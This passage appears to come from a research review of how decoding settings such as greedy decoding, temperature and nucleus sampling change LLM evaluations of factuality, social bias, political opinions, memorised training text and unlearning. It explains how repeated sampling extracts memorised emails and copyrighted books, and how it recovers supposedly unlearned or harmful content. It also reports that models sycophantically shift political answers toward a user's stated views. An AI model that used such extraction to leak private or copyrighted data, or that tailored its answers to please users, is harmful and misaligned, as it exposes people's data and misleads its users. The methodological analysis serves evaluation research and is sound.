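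Larger models made fewer of these errors under both decoding rules. The trend on TruthfulQA was the opposite, and Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of knowledge involved. Larger models recall facts such as names and dates better, whereas TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions.

Lee and colleagues also showed that the choice is not simply between greedy decoding and sampling. They suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, when fewer words can keep it true. Their rule, called factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the nucleus threshold as a sentence goes on:

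$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ sets how fast the threshold falls, and $\omega$ is its lowest allowed value. With $p$ and $\lambda$ at 0.9 and $\omega$ at 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards, and it returns to 0.9 at the next sentence. At these settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had 42.1% unsupported names, close to the greedy figure, and 7.1% repetition. The best rule may depend on the subject. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) tested this rule, called factual-nucleus sampling, on a Llama 2 chat model, along with one that decodes greedily when the model's confidence is high and samples otherwise. Factual-nucleus sampling did well in science, education and general questions, and the other rule did well in biomedicine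 and science.

The gap that Lee and colleagues found may be much smaller for current models answering specific questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four recent models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for most models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference to how closely answers matched the reference answers. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose similarity score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

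Greedy decoding (temperature 0) isn't reliably more accurate in these newer tests. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about documents, using 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but for most models it could also increase the rate of made-up answers. At the shortest document length, accuracy typically differed by about two points between the best and worst temperatures.

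Scores can drop much more at temperatures above the usual settings. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3.

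## Social bias and stated opinions: when the decoding setting changes the direction

The decline on TruthfulQA was large, so a change of decoding rule was unlikely to reverse it. Claims about social bias are easier to reverse because they depend on a difference between two groups, which is often small. In two studies from 2022, changing a single sampling setting changed which group a model seemed to favour.

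### How researchers measure bias in generated text

A model that writes offensive text about everyone equally is toxic but not biased, in the sense used here. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, treat toxicity as a property of single texts and social bias as a difference between output distributions. To find that difference, a researcher gives the model pairs of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". If $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the probabilities of a continuation $x$ after the two prompts, one measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

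$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_1(x)-p_2(x)|$$

This is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose that after "The woman worked as", a model gives "a nurse" a probability of 0.40, "a doctor" 0.35 and "a teacher" 0.25. After "The man worked as", the probabilities of "a nurse" and "a doctor" are swapped. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.05, but greedy decoding always picks "a nurse" for the woman and "a doctor" for the man, which raises the distance to 1. Greedy decoding can also hide a large bias. If "a doctor" has a probability of 0.9 for men and 0.4 for women but ranks first for both, the greedy answers are identical.

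Researchers who study longer text usually sample some continuations, score each one with an automatic tool and compare the averages. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, use the ratio

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{x \in G_1}\phi(x)}{\frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{x \in G_2}\phi(x)}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the texts generated for the two groups and $\phi(x)$ is the tool's score for a text. If $\phi$ measures toxicity and $G_1$ is the texts about women, a ratio above 1 means that women received the more toxic text.

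### A reversal in GPT-2

Akyürek and colleagues tested how much this ratio depends on choices that researchers often make without discussing them. They mostly used GPT-2 and the prompts in BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and sampled 20 completions per prompt.

With completions of ten tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reversed the bias, from more toxic text about women to more toxic text about men. The starting difference was probably small, since the ratio for ten tokens was 1.07 under the default settings. A small change can push such a ratio below 1, and the researchers give no margins of error.

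Greedy decoding gave disproportionately high ratios, which looks like the exaggeration in the nurse and doctor example. But the greedy condition had only one completion per prompt, while the sampled conditions had 20, so the conditions differed in the amount of data as well as the decoding rule.

Suppose there are 100 prompts per group and nearly every text has a toxicity of 0.01. One text about women with a toxicity of 0.9 raises the ratio to 1.89 with one completion per prompt, but only to 1.04 with 20. If the toxic text is equally likely to be about a man, the ratio with one completion per prompt is either 1.89 or 0.53. These average 1.21, so noise alone tends to push this kind of ratio above 1.

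The greedy ratios at different lengths aren't independent evidence either, because a 50-token greedy text begins with the 10-token one. A fairer test would be to compute the ratio from one sampled completion per prompt, then repeat this with each of the other 19 completions. If the greedy ratio were higher than nearly all 20 sampled ratios, the decoding rule would be the likely cause.

Several other choices moved the result as much as temperature did. On BOLD, the toxicity ratio of women to men rose from 1.07 with ten tokens to 1.43 with 50. On simple templates, such as "The woman is the most", it was 1.27 with ten tokens and 1.23 with 50. The ratio of Sikhism to Hinduism was 18 with ten tokens and 3.8 with 40. The ratio of 18 may be due more to a very low score for Hinduism than to a high one for Sikhism, since dividing by a number close to zero gives a large ratio.

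The direction of the result also depended on the scoring tool. For the same model and prompts, two programs that rate how positive a text is gave ratios of 1.03 and 0.94. Akyürek and colleagues also ran GPT-3 with five completions per prompt. The table shows the toxicity ratios for ten tokens from two scoring tools.

| Prompts | Temperature | Detoxify | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
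| BOLD | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| Templates | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Templates | 0.6 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

Here temperature changed the size of the ratio but not its direction. At both temperatures on BOLD, which group seemed worse off depended on the choice of tool, so that choice was a bigger problem than the decoding rule.

The measured bias also depended on how the samples were summarised. When Akyürek and colleagues kept only the most toxic of 20 completions per prompt, GPT-2's text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times as toxic as its text about European Americans. The ratio fell to 1.05 when they averaged the ten most toxic completions. The worst-of-25 scores in early toxicity protocols may therefore not reflect how a model treats a group on average.

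### More varied text is more negative

Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, provide better evidence about the decoding rule itself. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo over a range of temperatures, nucleus thresholds and values of $k$ in top-k sampling, and generated 100 texts per prompt at every setting, so the amount of data stayed the same. They measured the share of texts that had a negative tone or showed a group in a bad light ("negative regard").

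In this study too, GPT-2 went from favouring Christians to favouring Muslims as the nucleus threshold rose past about 0.65. With GPT-Neo, the favoured group switched between Black and white people at a $k$ of about 250. The groups are nearly equal close to these crossing points, so a claim about which one the model favours means little there. A more worrying problem is that two researchers could choose settings on opposite sides of a crossing point and publish opposite conclusions.

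More varied text was also more negative. The correlation between variety and the share of negative texts was above 0.83 on one set of prompts and above 0.90 on BOLD. Vocabulary seems to be part of the reason, since raising the nucleus threshold produced more words from a list of negative terms.

The gap between groups usually shrank at the same time. The table shows the share of texts with negative regard in two of their examples.

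| Model and setting | Group | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature | Women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| | Men | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| GPT-Neo, nucleus threshold | Christians | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| | Atheists | 37.6% | 45.5% |

The gap between men and women fell from 11.0 points to 4.8, and the gap between Christians and atheists fell from 23.4 to 10.6. The gaps narrowed because text about both groups got worse, but faster for the favoured group. A developer who wants equal treatment would therefore choose a high setting, and one who wants little negative text would choose a low one. The results don't identify a neutral setting that would reveal the model's true bias.

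The research that both studies criticise already used sampling. According to Dhamala and colleagues, most earlier studies of bias in generated text used a software library's default settings or chose a decoding rule with little discussion, and some did not report it. Drawing many samples makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate still describes the model's behaviour at only one setting, so the paper has to report that setting. Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a table of results across several prompt sets, decoding settings and scoring tools.

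### Bias in newer models

Later studies have found that lowering the temperature doesn't consistently make models look more or less biased. Several test whether programs written by a model treat people differently by traits such as age or gender. In *Bias Unveiled* (2024), the bias score of CodeLlama-70b rose from 28.34% to 65.19% as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the score of Google's codechat-bison fell as the temperature did, and other models showed no steady trend.

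*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) reports that the bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.51 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1, while that of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B hardly changed. A greedy test would have overstated the bias that Llama users see at temperature 1, but the model's code was often biased at both settings. The quality of the code also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65, so raising the temperature is a doubtful remedy.

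The effect of a decoding setting can depend on how bias is measured, even within one study. In tests of Nepali stereotypes, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a higher nucleus threshold made models agree slightly more with biased statements, but their rate of biased sentence completions stayed between 74.0% and 75.1%. *DIF* (2025), which took the most common of three sampled answers to each question, found that changing the temperature made bias scores much noisier, with no clear pattern.

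The problem also affects diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested three of them with 24 combinations of sampling settings, and both the bias scores and the ranking of the models varied.

*B-score* (2025) reports asking GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9 in 1,000 separate requests. At temperature zero, the answer was always 7. At temperature 1.5, it was still 7 about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a fair choice. Greedy decoding therefore identified a real preference for 7 but greatly exaggerated its size.

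### A survey answer and the spread behind it

Researchers also give models questionnaires made for people and report the answers as the model's opinions or values. There were early signs that these answers depend on decoding. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a review of the field, cites a 2022 study in which GPT-3's stated age, gender, personality and values changed significantly with temperature.

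Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to name only one album as the best ever. In 50 runs at temperature 0.8, it named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and the Beatles' *Abbey Road* 10%. The split was 88 to 12 at temperature 1.3 and 82 to 18 at 2.0, so the leading answer was stable. They then added information to the prompt. These are some of the results at temperature 0.8, with the total variation distance from the original answers.

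| Added to the prompt | *The Dark Side of the Moon* | *Abbey Road* | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | |
| The user is female | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| The user is Spanish | 80% | 20% | 0.10 |
| *The Dark Side of the Moon* is overrated | 74% | 26% | 0.16 |
| The user is American | 36% | 64% | 0.54 |

Anyone who recorded only the most common answer would see no effect in the middle three rows and a complete reversal in the last. Similarly, the answers moved gradually towards *Abbey Road* as the stated age rose, but the most common answer changed only once, between 60 and 70.

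With only 50 runs, the ten-point changes at this temperature may be due to chance. If a model gives an answer in 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The result for female users is a little stronger because the share for *The Dark Side of the Moon* also rose at the other two temperatures.

Sampling doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino let the model answer freely, it listed several albums, usually with the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* generally third or fourth. The 90 to 10 split describes the answers to one question in one format, so it would be a mistake to call it the model's taste in music.

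The difference between the most common answer and the spread of answers matters most when researchers use models to stand in for groups of people. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) asks a model several times how a voter with a given profile would vote, records each party's share of the runs, and assigns the voter to the majority party. If the model answers "Democrat" 60% of the time for every profile, this rule makes nearly every voter a Democrat, much as greedy scoring can turn a 60% success rate into a perfect score. Adding up the shares instead of the majority choices would avoid this.

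Another approach is to ask the model to write down the whole distribution. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weights models assign probabilities to 300 airports that a traveller might choose. Their main findings held under greedy decoding, where a list covered 27 destinations, compared with 32 at temperature 0.2. A greedy answer can therefore describe a spread of choices, but the percentages the model writes may differ from how often it would name each airport if asked for just one.

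### Political opinions at temperature zero and one

The Political Compass Test is a popular way to measure the politics of language models. It has 62 statements, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reviewed 12 articles that gave the test to models. Some of these studies very likely used a nonzero temperature but asked each question only once, so they reported one random draw as the model's position.

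Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, computed each model's expected score on the test from the probabilities it gives to the four answer options, without sampling any answers. They worked out the test's scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each version of a model.

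They divided the variance of a model's score $C$ into two parts, where $s$ is the way of asking:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}_s[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid s)]+\operatorname{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C\mid s])$$

The first part is how much the answers to one fixed prompt vary, and the second is how much the average answer changes from one prompt to another. For their four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced the first and increased the second, while the total stayed roughly flat. They write that greedy decoding "hides uncertainty inside prompt dependence".

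Suppose a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, and its answer is scored +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree". It agrees with a probability of 0.52 under one wording of the prompt and 0.48 under another. With sampling, the average scores are +0.04 and −0.04, so nearly all the variance is within each prompt. Greedy decoding always gives +1 under the first wording and −1 under the second, so all the variance is between prompts. The total variance is 1 in both cases. A researcher who used greedy decoding with only the first wording would get "agree" on every run, even though its probability is only 0.52.

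The Qwen models showed this shift much more than the Gemma models, whose probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Debevc and colleagues recommend temperature 1, partly on the grounds that it maximises the difference between the political roles they asked models to play. But in their own curves, this difference falls steadily as the temperature rises. A better reason to use temperature 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

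The best-known political finding, that language models lean left and libertarian, held under both methods. Most of the models leaned this way on average when scored by their probabilities. When Debevc and colleagues looked only at the most probable answer to each statement, the larger models still leaned this way. For the largest Gemma model, about 70% of these answers were in that direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

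An average can also mislead. A model that strongly agrees half the time and strongly disagrees the other half has the same expected score as one with mild views that cancel out. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the compass because its answers were almost unrelated to the content of the statements, so it would be wrong to call it a centrist.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, directly compared temperature zero with repeated sampling. They gave six models 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, chosen because Democrats and Republicans answer them very differently. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93%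 when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

The main experiment used one answer per question at temperature 1. To check the result, Törnberg and Schimmel drew three more answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature zero. In most cases the model chose the same option in all four sampled runs. At temperature zero, every model still moved further towards Republicans than towards Democrats. The asymmetry averaged 0.070 on their distance scale and changed by at most about 0.02. The direction is therefore well supported, though for some models the size could be wrong by a quarter or more.

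One of the six models was GPT-5, whose interface has rejected temperature zero, so its supposedly greedy run may also have been sampled. If so, the comparison covers at most five models.

Using a single answer per question could also have distorted the comparison with human voters. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans agree with a statement, and that a model also agrees 55% of the time. Its greedy answer is always "agree", which is closer to the Democrats' 70%. This matters less when the parties are far apart, and even less if the model nearly always gives the same answer, as these models did.

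Didenko and colleagues found similar stability in a test of cultural values. They gave models short scenarios with two reasonable choices, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. For 11 models, they compared temperature zero with the temperature that each vendor recommends. No model's score changed significantly, and the rankings at the two settings correlated at 0.97 on one value scale and 0.99 on the other. Two of the 11 gave identical results on every usable scenario at temperature zero, so the test probably covered only ten different models.

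The role the scenario gave the model had a much larger effect. On average, the 20 models in the main test made secular or independent choices 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. In both this study and Törnberg and Schimmel's, a researcher with a limited budget would have learned more from varying the context of the question than the temperature.

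## Memorised and supposedly forgotten text

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which is a problem if the passages are private or under copyright. Researchers have used greedy decoding both to measure how much text a model has memorised and to check whether a developer has made a model forget something. They found more memorised text by sampling than the greedy tests had found. The sampling results weakened the claims of forgetting more than the measurements of memorisation, because a greedy test can't show that a model will never produce the text.

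### The greedy test for memorised text

The standard test for memorisation is discoverable extraction. Researchers take a passage from the training data, give the model the beginning, and check whether its greedy continuation matches the rest exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of training data that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model greedily continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number counts as extractable.

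The researchers applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and checked the last 50 tokens of each passage. The share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. It also rose with the number of copies of a passage in the training data and with the length of the prompt. For the largest model, the share was 33% with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. These figures are high because the researchers chose many passages that occur hundreds of times. From a random sample, they estimated that at least 1% of the training data was extractable.

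A larger model might simply be better at guessing how a passage continues. GPT-2, which was trained on different text, served as a check. Given the same prompts, it completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Carlini and colleagues wanted to find as much memorised text as possible. They left out random sampling, which they considered "antithetical" to that goal, because earlier research had found that it produces more new phrases. They tried beam search with a beam width of 100, which on average found just under two percentage points more memorised text than greedy decoding, and they concluded that the decoding rule made little difference. But beam search, like greedy decoding, gives a single deterministic answer, so this comparison couldn't show what repeated sampling would find.

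A greedy result leaves the probability of a passage very uncertain. If a model produces a passage more than half the time when sampled, every token in it must have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding will reproduce it. Failure to reproduce a passage therefore shows only that its probability is 50% or less. Greedy decoding can also reproduce passages with much lower probabilities. If each of 50 tokens ranks first with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, but sampling does so only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the time.

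The prompt can matter as much as the decoding rule. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 greedily continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, and a method similar to beam search got 500 digits right. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159" instead, greedy decoding alone produced 799 correct digits.

### Measuring the probability of a passage

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with the probability $p_z$ that the model produces the rest of passage $z$. Calculating $p_z$ takes no more computing than the greedy test. For the Pythia passage described earlier, which greedy decoding misses, $p_z$ is 16.2%, so the model needs 14 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the rest at least once.

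They measured extraction on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of Pythia's training data, using top-k sampling with $k = 40$. The last column of the table gives the share of passages that sampling could extract with unlimited attempts.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.30% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The gap grew with model size, from about 8 percentage points to 13, although the ratio fell from about seven to five. Among phone numbers that occur several times in the training data, the gap was also larger for those repeated more often. The maximum is a worst case because it includes passages that might take an enormous number of attempts to generate.

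For Pythia 2.8B, sampling matched the greedy rate after about 17 attempts per passage if a 50% chance of success was enough, and after about 169 if the chance had to be 99.9%. Both figures imply a probability of about 4% per attempt, so about 1.3% of the passages had a probability of 4% or more. Sampling each passage once may therefore produce less memorised text than the greedy rate suggests, but sampling it hundreds of times will produce more.

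The main trends from the greedy research also held under sampling, where extraction increased with model size and repetition. However, Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding and a lower one under sampling for any given number of attempts.

With enough attempts, a model might by luck produce a text that wasn't in its training data. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. When a text had to have a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails counted as extractable, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Spam and office email are different kinds of text, so the comparison isn't perfect, but luck seems to explain little of the result.

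### Copyrighted books

A copyright case concerns particular works, so an average over a whole training set is of limited use. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that 14 models assigned to passages from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training.

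For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. They used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability of the other 50 under top-k sampling with $k = 40$. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The table shows some exceptions, along with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models. Each figure is the share of a book's text that lies in at least one passage with the given probability or higher.

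| Model | Book | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but its average extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, too low to suggest this.

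The windows overlap, and each character counts if any window containing it qualifies, so high coverage doesn't mean that the model will reproduce the whole book in one continuous run. But Cooper and colleagues got a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with deterministic decoding, starting from the first few words of the first chapter. Sampling isn't needed to detect memorisation this thorough. Greedy decoding would also find every passage counted in the last column of the table, for the reason given above.

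The researchers ran two checks for false positives. In the first, they used Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and gave it prompts of up to 800 tokens from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They found extractable text in only four small areas, where the book quotes widely copied material such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. In the second, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of these books, none of the other passages, which numbered about 62,000, had a probability as high as 1 in $10^{15}$.

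This is strong evidence that the 0.1% threshold identifies memorised text, and a lower threshold might have worked too. The evidence doesn't settle how much a court should care about a passage that takes a thousand attempts on average to appear. Cooper and colleagues also distinguish whether a passage is memorised from whether it matters legally, but add that a deterministic method can often produce a nearly identical version of such a passage in one attempt.

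### Near matches

The standard test misses memorised text partly because it uses greedy decoding and partly because it requires an exact match. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Wikipedia in which Pythia's greedy continuation placed a Polish village south-west of Sierakowice instead of east of it. The rest was almost the same as the original, but the test counted the passage as a failure. Sampling produced the exact text 9.74% of the time.

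In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. They counted a continuation as a near match if at most five token changes would turn it into the original.

| Method | Exact match | Near match allowed |
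|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% under top-k sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Accepting near matches added about one percentage point to the greedy rate, slightly more than switching to sampling added to the exact-match rate. Greedy decoding therefore explains only part of the undercount.

The near-match probability is difficult to compute because a passage has a huge number of possible variants. Estimating it reliably by plain sampling could take about 100,000 answers per passage. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to collect the most probable variants and added up their probabilities. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a lower bound, so the true figure could be higher than 2.57%. On Wikipedia text from after the model's training, the rates stayed close to zero.

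Some of the near matches differ from the original in trivial ways. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B gave a probability of 0.777 to a version with an extra space after a dash. Across the book, 1,606 passages fell short of the threshold on exact matches but passed it when near matches were included. For 80% of these, the exact text could not appear under top-k sampling.

### Claims that a model has forgotten

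*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test that leads either to a claim that the model has memorised a text or to no claim. If greedy decoding fails to reproduce a memorised passage, the count of memorised passages is too low, but the test makes no false statement about any of them. Researchers who study unlearning, however, need to show that the information is gone, and one failed attempt to extract it is weak evidence for that.

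Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information, such as personal data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge, but keeps its other abilities. Developers usually do this by training the model further on a "forget set" of examples it should no longer answer and a "retain set" of examples it should still answer.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget *Harry Potter*. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The greedy answers indicated that the model retained no information about the books. Under sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

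To interpret this figure, one has to know how large the sample was and how cautious the bound is. By default, they drew 1,024 answers per question, with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. If $S$ of $n$ sampled answers leak, the binomial upper bound is the leak rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{S}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $S$ leaks or fewer. At any leak rate above the bound, the chance of a result this low is less than $\alpha$. If none of the 1,024 answers leak, the bound is about 0.29% at 95% confidence. Scholten and colleagues used 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 0.45%.

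With 1,024 answers at 99% confidence, an upper bound above 10% requires about 80 leaks, or an observed rate of about 8%, whereas a small sample could produce one with few leaks. The 38% therefore reflects frequent leaks and not just a cautious bound. It may still include lucky guesses, since a model that had never seen the books might name the right keyword for some questions.

Scholten and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model learns facts about them only when researchers train it on those facts. Scholten and colleagues used several methods to train Phi-1.5, a small model, to forget a tenth of the data. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

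| Unlearning method | Greedy score | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| NPO with their own addition | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The greedy score matched the sampled mean for gradient difference, gradient ascent and NPO, and was higher than the mean for RMU. Greedy decoding therefore did not understate the average for any of the methods, and it ranked them in the same order as sampling did. However, it did not show the spread of scores across samples, which matters when a single revealing answer can do harm.

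Their bound for graded scores is looser than the binomial one. It adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$, which is 0.047 with their settings, to the share of sampled answers that score above a chosen value. The bound is therefore at least 4.7%, even if no sampled answer scores above that value.

The addition in the last row trains the model to put nearly all of its probability on one answer to each forget-set question, and sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence is above 0.9. This removes the variation between sampled answers, so the greedy answer fairly represents what users will see. Repeated sampling becomes much less useful to someone looking for the information, but the information may still be in the model.

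Scholten and colleagues extended the comparison to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They sampled 128-token answers from Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and used a HarmBench classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was harmful. They conclude that greedy decoding gave a false impression of safety here too, and that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned or toxic information. The *Harry Potter* result doesn't support so strong a claim, since the leak probability was probably no more than 10% for 62% of the questions.

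### Leaks and lucky guesses

The TOFU scores in that study have a weakness. Correct answers in TOFU are full sentences, of which only a small part is the secret, so an answer with the wrong name can still overlap heavily with the right one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, make this point and instead use another model to check whether an answer implies the correct one. They sampled 200 answers per question and estimated the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$:

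$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer. If each answer scores 0 or 1, this is the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers, averaged over the questions. The table shows some of their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B at temperature 1. The retrained model is a control that was trained without the forget set.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
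|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model couldn't leak facts it had never seen, yet it scored 0.622 with 128 answers. Either it guessed many of them correctly or the judge accepted wrong answers. In a test on news articles, the question was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts, perhaps because a nearby number is an obvious guess.

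The unlearned models should therefore be compared with 0.622, not zero. At 128 answers, NPO's score is 47% of the way from the retrained model's score to the original model's, and gradient difference's is 81% of the way, so both methods seem to leave real knowledge in the model. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model, so this test gives no evidence that they leak. The paper's claim that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is stronger than these results support.

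RULE samples from the model during training to find leaks and adds the leaking answers to the forget set. The resulting model scores far below the retrained model, which is what a developer would want if the information must never appear. But a model that had never learned the facts would guess some of them, so RULE doesn't restore that behaviour.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* (2025) introduces FADE, which measures how closely an unlearned model matches a reference model that never saw the data. It compares the probabilities that the two models assign to texts they generate. An unlearning method could score badly either by leaking the data or by suppressing answers too much. FADE requires training the reference model, which is practical for a benchmark but may be too expensive for a large commercial model.

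The sampling settings also affect the result. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that with a nucleus threshold of 0.2, the TOFU scores barely rose with the number of answers sampled, even at temperature 1. Such a low threshold often leaves only the most probable token, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. An unlearning evaluation that uses sampling can therefore still miss the retained information that greedy decoding misses.

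Greedy decoding was a better guide to which method worked best. The researchers report that the methods nearly always ranked in the same order under greedy decoding and sampling. One exception in their table is that LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with one answer but more with 128.

Repeated attempts are especially hard to interpret on multiple-choice questions, because a model that picks one of four options at random has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the NPO model scored 26% however many answers the researchers sampled, the same as its greedy score. Random guesses would have raised the score, so the model must have kept choosing the same options. Its free-form answers were gibberish, which leaks no hazardous knowledge but is also a sign that the training had damaged the model.

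## Refusal of harmful requests: stable averages and unstable prompts

In the unlearning tests, greedy decoding ranked the methods well but gave much less information about whether a particular fact could leak. Tests of refusal have a similar problem. A model's overall refusal rate is often about the same under greedy decoding and sampling, but the model may refuse a particular request in one run and not in the next.

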